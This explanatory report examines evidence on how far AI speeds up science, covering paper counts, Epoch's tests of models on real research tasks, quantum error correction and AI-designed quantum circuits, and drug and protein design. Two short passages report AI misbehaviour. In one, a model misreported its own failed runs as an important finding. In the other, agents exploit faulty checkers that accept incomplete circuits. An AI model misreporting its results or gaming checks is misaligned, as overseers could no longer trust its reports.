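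### Evidence from scientific papers

In the largest study so far of AI's effect on scientific output, Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI from their titles and abstracts, and its classifications largely matched those of human experts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research leaders about 1.4 years earlier.

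AI may not have caused all of this difference, since ambitious scientists with good funding may adopt new tools first. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists can also publish three times as many papers without making three times as much progress, by dividing the same findings among more papers.

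To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took equal-sized samples and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 percent shorter for papers that used AI than for other papers, meaning that their topics were less varied. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

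The narrowing seems to come from the availability of data. AI was most common where data were already plentiful, and a topic's popularity or funding priority made almost no difference. Researchers who concentrate on the best-documented problems may solve them faster but find fewer new ones. If new technologies come from combining what already exists, finding fewer new problems could slow later progress even while the number of papers rises.

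The study provides little evidence about current AI, because most of the AI papers used older methods such as image classifiers and the data end in March 2025. The method detected AI use in only 0.75 percent of all the papers studied. Even if none of that research would have happened without AI, AI would have added less than 1 percent to the total. The method also misses uses that authors don't mention in a title or abstract, such as help with writing or programming.

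### Tests on real research tasks

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested newer models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks such as planning a research project, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A human would have had to correct the work on every task.

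A nearly finished piece of research can be worth little. In one case, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which someone who checked only the final report might have believed.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two had similar scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

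The best score rose by 17 points in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had already removed the task of making simple charts from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. AI may take over research tasks in general this way, saving limited time while people still have to check and repair its work, and much more once they no longer do. The share of work that AI speeds up could then rise suddenly even if test scores rise steadily.

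### AI's effect on AI research

AI research should be among the first fields to speed up, because much of it is writing software and running experiments on computers. Benjamin Jones describes a test called PaperBench, which divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in 2025 could do 21 percent of this work. Models have improved greatly since then. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted.

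AI companies are also using their own products more. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. This spending shows that the company expects a benefit, but not how large the benefit is. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. They were using the tools of early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to AI's effect now, but it is still a reason to prefer measured speeds to researchers' impressions.

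Linford reported that in November 2026 evaluators said Anthropic's pace had doubled. If AI alone caused the doubling, Amdahl's law implies that it was speeding up at least half of the work. But Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring people and buying chips, and it has had plenty of money for both. To separate these causes, researchers could give similar teams the same computing power and let only some of them use the latest AI.

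Experiments limit AI research too. Training a large model takes weeks or months on expensive chips, however good the idea being tested. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests that if AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies, simple trends should continue to predict how well models perform, and computing power, energy and data should continue to limit them. Makrehchi would see a break with the past if AI systems substantially improved their own training without human oversight. Human researchers working faster with AI, even twice as fast, would not meet that standard.

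### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so AI can in principle do nearly all of the work, which puts p in the formula close to 100 percent. Benjamin Jones says a superhuman AI could speed up progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, but that the gain might be modest in fields such as drug development and particle physics.

Mathematicians can also check a proof automatically by writing it in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program verifies every step. An AI can then attempt a proof thousands of times, and each failure uses only some computing time. Developers can use the same check in training, rewarding a model for each correct proof without asking an expert to read it. Judging a research plan, by contrast, takes an experienced person, and people may disagree. This difference helps explain why the model that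 solved 98 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems met only 65 percent of the requirements for ordinary work at Epoch.

People still have to decide what to prove and check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows, but not whether the definitions describe the physics, so OpenAI asked physicists to examine the computer-checked version of the Yang–Mills proof. Such checking could become the next bottleneck. A specialist can compare a short statement with its formal version fairly quickly, but understanding an argument of more than a thousand pages well enough to use it elsewhere may take years.

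Testing a protein is slower and more expensive than checking a proof. A laboratory had to make each of the 322 designed proteins and measure whether it attached to its target. A protein that attaches is still far from being a medicine, since it may be unstable, poisonous or useless against the disease. AI can reduce the number of failures, but laboratories still have to make and test the remaining candidates.

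Success in mathematics therefore doesn't mean that other fields will soon move as fast, even when the mathematics is about those fields. For example, the 2008 conjecture that AI proved in November concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, but proving it doesn't make qubits more reliable.

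## Quantum computing

Quantum computers are not yet useful, mainly because their hardware makes too many errors. They store information in qubits, which engineers make from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. A group of n qubits can be in a combination of all 2^n strings of n bits, but measuring them yields only one string. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel out before measurement, and a little heat or imperfect control can spoil the cancellation.

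### The long wait after 1994

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers quickly. It could break RSA encryption, which is secure only because ordinary computers factor slowly. Many physicists doubted that anyone would ever run it on a large number. In a 1996 article quoted in *Quantum error correction gets real* (Preskill, 2026), Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called a large quantum machine "the experimenter's nightmare" and expected error correction to become exceedingly difficult beyond a few operations.

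Today's machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations. Preskill describes them as increasingly useful for science but of "limited commercial value", and thinks a wide range of applications will need billions or trillions of operations. Measured by commercial usefulness, the field has been stable, at close to zero, since it began.

An ordinary computer can guard against errors by keeping several copies of a bit and using the majority value. Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, and measuring one destroys its superposition. In 1995 Shor found a way around both problems. As Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains, many physical qubits jointly hold one "logical" qubit, and extra qubits repeatedly check whether neighbours still have the right relation, without revealing what they hold. A program called a decoder uses the pattern of failed checks to work out which errors probably occurred.

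### The error threshold

The extra qubits make errors too, so a larger group helps only if each part is reliable enough. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the standard approximation:

p_L ≈ A (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

- p_L is the error rate of the logical qubit.
- p is the error rate of the physical parts, and p_th is the threshold.
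- d is the code distance, which rises with the size of the group.
- A is a constant that depends on the design.

The exponent is the smallest number of errors that can make the code fail. For a distance-7 code it is (7 + 1)/2 = 4, because the code can correct any three errors but not every set of four.

The table assumes that A is 1 percent.

| Physical error rate | Distance 3 | Distance 7 | Distance 15 |
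|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the threshold | 1 in 69 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 23 |
| At the threshold | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Half the threshold | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 25,600 |
| A tenth of the threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |

*Logical error rates from the formula.*

Adding qubits increases logical errors if the physical error rate is above the threshold, but cuts them exponentially if it is below. If engineers reduce the physical error rate by a factor of 2.4, from 1.2 times the threshold to half of it, logical errors at code distance 15 fall by a factor of about 1,100.

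Quantum computing is a good candidate for sudden change because its parts can improve steadily for decades with little practical result before large machines start to work. Forecasters also know roughly what error rate the parts must reach, whereas they knew of no comparable threshold for neural networks. Theorists had proved by the late 1990s that such a threshold existed, and they later put it at roughly 1 percent for the surface code, the most studied design.

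### Hardware since December 2024

In December 2024 Google reported that its superconducting Willow chip had crossed the threshold. According to *Quantum Technologies* (2026), Google built one distance-7 logical qubit from 101 physical ones, with an error rate of 0.143 percent per round of checks, or about 1 in 700. Each increase of two in the code distance cut the error rate by a suppression factor of 2.14. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that this experiment stored a qubit but did not compute with it, and that Google decoded the data afterwards. In a separate test with a distance-5 code, Google decoded the data as it arrived.

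Quantinuum's Helios, which uses 98 trapped ions as qubits, did far better in October 2026. Lavasani and colleagues built a distance-7 logical qubit from 73 of the ions and measured about 5 errors per million rounds. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported this as a record. The estimate rests on only 3 failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 per million.

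The suppression factor matters even more than the record, because it determines how large a logical qubit has to be.

| | Google, 2024 | Helios, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error rate per round at distance 7 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Suppression factor | 2.14 | 12 |
| Physical qubits for 1 error in a million rounds | 1,457 | 121 |
| Physical qubits for 1 error in a trillion rounds | about 7,900 | about 660 |

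*The last two rows are extrapolations and assume that the suppression factor stays the same in larger codes.*

Crossing the threshold is therefore only a first step. The error rate of Google's chip was below the threshold, but the chip would still need well over a thousand physical qubits for each reliable logical qubit. Halving the error rate of its physical qubits would cut that number to about 450.

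Helios's two large disadvantages are its small size and low speed. It cannot hold two distance-7 logical qubits, so Lavasani and colleagues tested logical operations only up to distance 5, where about 1 in 14,000 failed. A round of checks seems to take at least a few milliseconds, compared with about a microsecond on Google's chip. At those speeds, a billion rounds would take Google's chip about 18 minutes and Helios more than a month.

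Other groups have reported many more logical qubits, but the counts are not comparable. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, explains that the company Infleqtion fitted 30 logical qubits into 80 atoms with a code that detects errors but doesn't correct them, so users must discard any run in which an error appears. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a detected error, only about 1 run in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps.

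*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) makes the most striking recent claim, that a machine with 70 error-corrected logical qubits completed a calculation in autumn 2026 that would have taken ordinary computers years. No supercomputer could check the answer in a reasonable time, so confidence in it depends on the error correction. The result also doesn't show that the calculation is useful or that the same machine could run the much longer programs needed for chemistry.

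### Roadmaps and delivery

Companies have a mixed record of meeting their own targets. In 2020 IBM promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2023, and it delivered all three on time. Rigetti announced in 2018 that it would have a 128-qubit machine within a year, but its largest at the end of 2024 had 84. Quantinuum scheduled Helios for 2025 and launched it that November.

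These targets mostly counted physical qubits, and IBM's 1,121-qubit chip did not make quantum computers useful. The next targets are harder to meet. In 2025 IBM said that by 2029 it would build a machine with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million operations. Quantinuum has also aimed for a fully error-corrected machine in 2029. To run 100 million operations reliably, a machine needs an error rate of about 1 in 100 million per operation, roughly 7,000 times lower than Helios achieved for logical operations. The exponential suppression of errors makes this improvement possible in a few years, but only if companies can build much larger machines without making their parts less reliable.

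### Quantum programs designed by AI

AI has helped most with the programs that future quantum computers will run. A program that needs fewer qubits and operations can run on a smaller, less reliable machine. But researchers can't test a large quantum program by running it, because no quantum computer is big enough and ordinary computers can't simulate it.

*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) got around this with Lean, a proof-checking language. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI wrote a formal statement of what each program had to do, leaving blanks for the program, the resources it needed and the proofs. Teams of AI agents built on Gemini 4 filled in the blanks, and a separate checker rejected any answer that changed the statement. The teams shared results on a wiki and criticised one another's ideas at scheduled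 conferences. In the three scientific simulations, about 39 percent of the reduction in resources, on average, came from ideas that passed between teams.

The measure of computing resources was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is resource-intensive on error-corrected machines.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
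| Computing an arcsine | over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel absorbs energy | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| A chemical reaction driven by light | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| An enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

*Results from Shirobokov and colleagues.*

The arcsine result is the least important of the four. Its baseline dates from 2018, and because an arcsine is one routine inside larger programs, the whole program gains much less, by Amdahl's law. Formal proof also contributed little. The agents cut resource use 260-fold using circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and the proof-based stage then cut it by another 11 percent.

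The fusion result involved more physics. The earlier program accounted for every state the qubits could represent, including arrangements of electrons that can't exist. The agents' program represents the electrons on a grid in ordinary space, where the Pauli exclusion principle allows at most two at any point. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, though each step required somewhat more computation.

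For the enzyme, the gain from AI was similar to recent progress by other means. Published improvements had already roughly halved the computing resources needed by the best earlier program, and the agents then cut them by another factor of 2.5.

A month earlier, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, had used Anthropic's Claude on eight smaller building blocks. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), Claude received a plain-language specification of each circuit and an automatic evaluator that checked and scored its designs. In seven cases, Claude reduced both the number of qubits and the number of Toffoli gates, another resource-intensive operation.

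The eighth circuit performs modular inversion, a form of division needed for attacks on some widely used encryption. A quantum program can't just overwrite its temporary values, because they would stay entangled with the answer, so it has to undo the steps that produced them. This made divsteps, a fast classical method, impractical on quantum computers until Claude found a different way to undo the steps. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) identifies modular inversion as the most resource-intensive part of the code-breaking calculation that uses it, so this improvement should carry over to the whole program better than the arcsine one does.

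Some of the reported gains depend on weak baselines. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) reports that agents cut the cost in three design problems by up to 73 percent. The largest reduction was in arranging data on a chip, where a simple rule beat the published method even without agents. Faulty checkers are another risk, because agents will exploit them. An early version of one checker in the study would have accepted an incomplete circuit at half the true cost. Crichigno and Flammia found the fault by testing the checker on deliberately broken circuits, and fixed it before recording any scores.

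### AI in the hardware

AI has done less for the machines themselves. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its AlphaEvolve system suggested circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, which allowed Google to run complex molecular simulations on Willow. AI agents can also design circuits for error correction. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) had an agent write programs for preparing logical qubits, operating on them and moving them between codes. They checked exhaustively that single faults would not spread out of control.

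Neural networks can serve as decoders too. A decoder has to interpret each round of checks before too many more arrive, and the most accurate ones are often too slow. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated Helios data and tested them on real data from the machine. Both processed checks about ten times faster than the machine produced them. At distance 5, they failed in 37 and 29 of 21,600 runs, while the best slow decoder failed in 17. A conventional algorithm called Frontier failed in 18 and was fast enough to keep up, so Helios doesn't currently need an AI decoder. Superconducting chips might need one because their rounds are much faster.

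On Helios, ions sometimes slip out of the two states that represent 0 and 1, and the errors then spread to their neighbours. Using lasers to return the ions to those states made a larger difference, cutting logical errors by a factor of 8 at code distance 5. Improvements of this kind still require physicists to build and test equipment.

### When useful machines might arrive

Better programs reduce the hardware that a quantum computation needs, and the hardware itself is also improving. Anthropic concludes that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner than expected. For example, researchers estimated in 2012 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. The estimate fell to 20 million in 2019 and to under a million in 2025, halving about every 16 months on average without the help of AI agents.

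AI has continued this trend. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a search guided by language models to cut the product of logical qubits and gates by 70 percent compared with the 2025 design. This is a 3.3-fold reduction in about 18 months, compared with the 2.2-fold reduction that the earlier trend would have given. The comparison is loose because the earlier figures count physical qubits. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) warns that logical qubits and gates are only a rough guide to the cost of the hardware.

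The scientific simulations are still too large for quantum computers to run. Shirobokov and colleagues cite a projection that the first error-corrected machines will run about a million operations. Even after the agents' improvements, the enzyme calculation needs roughly a billion T gates and the fusion calculation about 100 billion per run. Closing the enzyme calculation's thousandfold gap through better programs alone would take about eight successive improvements as large as the one the agents made to it.

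Hardware could close the gap more easily because, in the threshold formula, the logical error rate falls exponentially as code distance increases. With Helios's suppression factor, making a logical qubit a thousand times more reliable takes about 2.8 times as many physical qubits. The agents' 11.8-fold saving on the fusion calculation relaxes the required error rate by about the same factor as one increase in code distance lowers the actual rate. But shorter programs also save time, which matters for a slow machine like Helios.

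How much sooner these savings would make a calculation possible depends on how fast the hardware improves. If the number of operations that machines can run reliably doubled every year, a 2.5-fold saving would bring a calculation forward by about 16 months and an 11.8-fold saving by about three and a half years. These would be one-off gains unless AI kept finding more, and they would matter only if engineers kept improving the hardware. AI has not yet clearly sped up that work.

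### A limit on quantum speed-ups

Even a perfect quantum computer would not speed up every calculation. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 makes one part of this limit precise. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, explains that the conjecture concerns how many times an algorithm has to read its input. Shor's algorithm is so fast because it exploits a repeating pattern. The conjecture applies to random input, which has no such pattern.

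Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T reads of a random string of bits to answer a yes-or-no question about it. The theorem shows that, for most such strings, an ordinary algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's chance of answering yes with a number of reads that grows only as a fixed power of T. This rules out an exponential advantage in reads in these cases. Smaller advantages are still possible, such as that of Grover's search algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps.

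The theorem covers only the number of reads, not total computing time, so it does not rule out much faster processing of the data. It also does not apply to problems with useful structure, such as factoring or simulating molecules. But it supports the view that quantum computers will greatly speed up some kinds of work rather than computing in general. If so, a transition in quantum hardware would affect chemistry and encryption long before it affected the whole economy.

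### Whether quantum computers help AI

Quantum computers do not yet help AI in any practical way. The OECD has called the benefits "largely theoretical", which still fits the evidence of late 2026, when the main achievements were storing logical qubits and running demonstrations.

Larger machines won't necessarily change this soon. Even where loading the data is not an obstacle, many proposed uses offer only the square-root speedup of Grover's algorithm. Suppose an ordinary system performs 10^15 steps a second and an error-corrected quantum computer performs 10^5. The quantum computer would be faster only on searches that take the ordinary system more than 10^20 steps, or about 28 hours. To break even, it would have to run 10 billion operations in a row, 100 times as many as IBM plans for 2029.

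## Synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists rely on sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters (bases) in DNA, and synthesis, which makes DNA with a chosen order. Sequencing has become about 170,000 times cheaper since 2001, but developing a new medicine still costs billions of dollars. This contrast between the tools and the medicines that depend on them makes biology a useful test of whether faster research steps speed up a whole field.

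### The cost of reading DNA

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked sequencing costs at the laboratories it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the figures up to May 2022, which divide into three periods.

| Period | Cost per human genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
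| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 34 months |

*Halving times calculated from the NHGRI figures.*

Until 2007, laboratories sequenced DNA with the same basic method, Sanger sequencing, and costs fell fairly steadily. New machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once ended that period. Over the next four years, costs fell as much as they would have in 16 years at the earlier pace.

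As with the cement preheater, the new machines were a better guide to this change than the cost curve, which showed no sign of it beforehand. From 2005, laboratories reported which types of sequencing machine they were running, and NHGRI often collected figures on new types before anyone relied on those machines.

It is less clear why the sharp fall ended. Laboratories could make the switch only once, and machines from one company, Illumina, soon did most of the sequencing. By early 2013 NHGRI had stopped collecting figures on two rival systems, so weak competition may have kept prices up. During the slower period, the cost still fell by two-thirds between April and July 2015, from $4,211 to $1,363, as laboratories began using Illumina's X Ten system. Excluding that drop, the cost halved only about every five years.

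The size of the 2008 transition depends on the measure. In six months, the cost per base fell 26-fold, but the cost per genome fell only about fivefold, because the new machines read such short fragments that laboratories had to cover each part of a genome about 30 times, compared with 6 times before. NHGRI's figures cover the cost of producing the data, but not of assembling the sequence or identifying and interpreting variants.

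Competition has since returned. *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* lists prices per genome of $200 for Illumina, $80 for Ultima and a planned $100 for Element. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome. These prices are not comparable with NHGRI's series, which includes labour, equipment and overheads.

### The cost of writing DNA

The cost of synthesizing DNA has fallen much more slowly than the cost of sequencing it. According to Robert Carlson (2022), a synthetic gene cost $4 per base in 2003 and $0.02 in 2017. That is a 200-fold fall, while the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 30,000-fold. At the 2017 price, synthesizing as many bases as a human genome contains would cost $60 million.

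Part of the reason is that the usual chemical method adds one base at a time, so even a small failure rate accumulates. *DNA storage* gives an example in which each addition works 99 percent of the time. Only 30 percent of chains would then reach 120 bases (0.99^120), and 13 percent would reach 200. The practical limit is around 300 bases, so companies have to build genes from shorter pieces.

Carlson thinks demand matters too. A better chip needs more transistors, so chipmakers sold more transistors as they became cheaper. A biologist needs only one copy of a finished DNA design, because cells can reproduce it. As synthetic DNA became cheaper, revenue hardly grew, and many synthesis companies went bankrupt or merged. Some had been selling DNA for less than it cost to make, so technical progress explains only part of the fall in price.

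Recent data on DNA synthesis are poor. *DNA storage* cites a market report that puts gene synthesis at about $0.09 per base pair, above Carlson's 2017 figure, but the two figures may not cover the same products. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) notes that manufacturers have released no relevant performance figures for synthesis machines since 2008. A recent speed-up in writing DNA could therefore have gone unnoticed.

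### Drugs approved per dollar of research

While biology's tools improved, drug research became less productive. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold after inflation. They called this "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell points out that some research tools had improved as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing even faster.

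By 2010, research spending per new drug averaged $2.17 billion, including the cost of failures, according to *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The article also extended the trend, as a deliberately ludicrous exercise, to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's output.

*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that drug research productivity had stopped falling around 2010 and had since risen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an average of 22 new drugs a year from 2005 to 2010 and 49 a year from 2020 to 2024. Research spending roughly doubled over that time before inflation, so approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar probably rose. Had the earlier decline continued, they would have fallen by another two-thirds between 2010 and 2024. The approval count somewhat overstates the improvement, because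 many newer drugs treat rare diseases or small groups of cancer patients and need smaller trials.

The sixty-year decline thus ended before modern AI could have had much effect. The measure went from declining rapidly to improving slowly, a modest transition.

### Why cheaper tools did not help more

*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a summary of the original paper, gives three of its main explanations: a new drug has to improve on all the good ones already available, regulators have become stricter, and companies moved towards testing large numbers of chemicals against a single molecule in the body without fully understanding the diseases involved.

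That last change helps explain how research could become faster and less productive at the same time. Suppose a company tests many candidates in the laboratory and develops the one with the best score. Its success depends on how many it tests and on how well the score predicts the effect in patients. If both the scores and the true effects follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the winner is

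quality = r × m(N)

where r is the correlation between score and effect, and m(N) is the average score of the best of N candidates, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Candidates tested | Weak test (r = 0.3) | Better test (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.92 |

*Expected quality of the chosen candidate, in standard deviations above the average.*

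A company that tests a million candidates with the weak test does slightly worse than one that tests a hundred with the better test, so halving the correlation cancels a 10,000-fold increase in speed. Scannell and Jim Bosley used a more detailed model in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) and found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation could matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates. They suspected that the industry had used up its most predictive tests, because those tests had led to good drugs and companies no longer needed to work on the same diseases.

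Cheap sequencing may eventually have helped drug developers choose better targets, the molecules that drugs act on. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Such evidence comes from studying the DNA of very many people, which became affordable only after the cost of sequencing collapsed. This looks like the delay after factory electrification, except that the benefit has been much smaller than the fall in cost.

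### Proteins and genomes designed with AI

AI has changed the early steps of this research most. By 2022 AlphaFold had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured in half a century. Biologists can now often begin with a predicted structure instead of spending months or years measuring one. But they can't tell from a structure whether blocking that protein will help a patient, so AlphaFold can remove an early delay without improving the odds of success later.

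Designing new proteins was harder, but success rates have risen sharply. Fewer than 0.1 percent of computer-designed antibodies used to attach to their targets. In 2025, Chai Discovery reported a rate of 16 percent for its Chai-2 model, with at least one success for half of its 52 targets. In autumn 2026, 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 succeeded, a rate of 11 percent. The two recent rates are hard to compare because the targets differed, but either would cut the number of tests per success from over a thousand to about ten.

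Enzymes are harder to design because they have to carry out a chemical reaction as well as attach to a molecule. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed enzymes that were tens of thousands of times more efficient than earlier designs for the same kind of reaction, though many natural enzymes are still far better.

Other models work on DNA directly. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025 after training it on about 9 trillion bases from all branches of life. Without special training for the task, it distinguished harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90 percent accuracy. Researchers also used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. These genomes are about 5,000 bases long, compared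 with several million for a typical bacterium. The price of writing DNA would limit how many genomes of that size researchers could test.

### Automated laboratories

If AI only produces more designs, laboratories become the bottleneck. The Wisconsin system mentioned earlier was built to automate laboratory testing as well. Jacob Rapp, Bennett Bremer and Philip Romero (2024) gave four AI agents the same task of making an enzyme withstand more heat. Each agent repeatedly chose versions for a robotic laboratory to test. All four found enzymes that stayed stable at temperatures at least 12°C higher than the starting versions did, after testing less than 2 percent of the possible combinations. The reported three- to sixfold speed-up relies on an estimate of how long people would have taken, because no human team did the same work for comparison.

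OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them. The cost of a gram of protein fell by 40 percent, from $698 to $422. The experiment used only one protein and one production method, and people still had to handle supplies and help with the procedures. The fall in cost was also much smaller than that in sequencing, where costs halved nearly ten times between 2007 and 2011.

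Both tasks suit automation because a machine can quickly measure something close to what the researchers want. The measurement that matters for a medicine is whether patients get better.

### One drug from target to trial

AI has shortened the early stages of developing rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico's AI picked out a protein called TNIK as a target, and generative AI then designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work took 18 months from finding the target to choosing the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) says companies typically take two and a half to four years to reach that point.

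| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | End of 2019 |
| Insilico chooses the molecule | About 18 months after starting |
| First safety tests end | About 30 months after starting |
| Journal publishes results from 71 patients | June 2025 |
| First patient joins the final trial | September 2026 |
| Last patient joins | November 2028 (planned) |
| First results | December 2029 (planned) |
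| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) |

*Most dates come from Proffitt and the 30-month figure from AJMC, both discussed below.*

Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the trial of Insilico's drug "surprisingly traditional". The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, and recruitment should take 26 months, more than twice as long as each patient's treatment.

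Insilico's drug project will take almost 11 years in total if everything goes to plan. By Insilico's own comparison, AI saved one to two and a half years, which makes the project 1.1 to 1.2 times faster. Even instant discovery would have saved only another 18 months. Adding hospitals could speed up recruitment, but it could not shorten the year of treatment.

The evidence that rentosertib works is also still limited. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) describes the earlier trial, which mainly tested safety. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The two confidence intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them gives a margin of error on the difference that just includes zero. Seven of the 18 had serious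 adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo.

### Whether AI chooses better candidates

Optimists reply that speed is the wrong measure because most drug candidates fail in trials. AI could greatly reduce the cost of new drugs by choosing candidates that succeed, even if each trial took as long as before. The selection formula supports this argument because it values better predictions far more than faster tests. Amodei's forecast of a century of biological progress in a decade depends on better experiments as well as faster ones.

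The trial record so far supports half of this argument. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small group of people. ProMarket puts the historical rate at about half. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug helps patients, the AI-discovered molecules succeeded about 40 percent of the time, no better than usual. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet at predicting which targets matter in a disease.

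The samples are too small to settle this. The analysis covered about two dozen molecules, and only about ten had finished Phase II. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74 percent. Young companies with few products may also keep developing a doubtful drug that a large firm would drop, which would raise their Phase I success rate.

Success in Phase I saves less money than one might expect, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the three phases of trials cost $5 million, $20 million and $100 million per drug, and 60 percent of drugs pass Phase III.

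| Pass rates in Phases I and II | Approved out of 100 candidates | Trial costs per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% (usual) | 12 | $292 million |
| 85% and 40% (AI so far) | 20 | $275 million |
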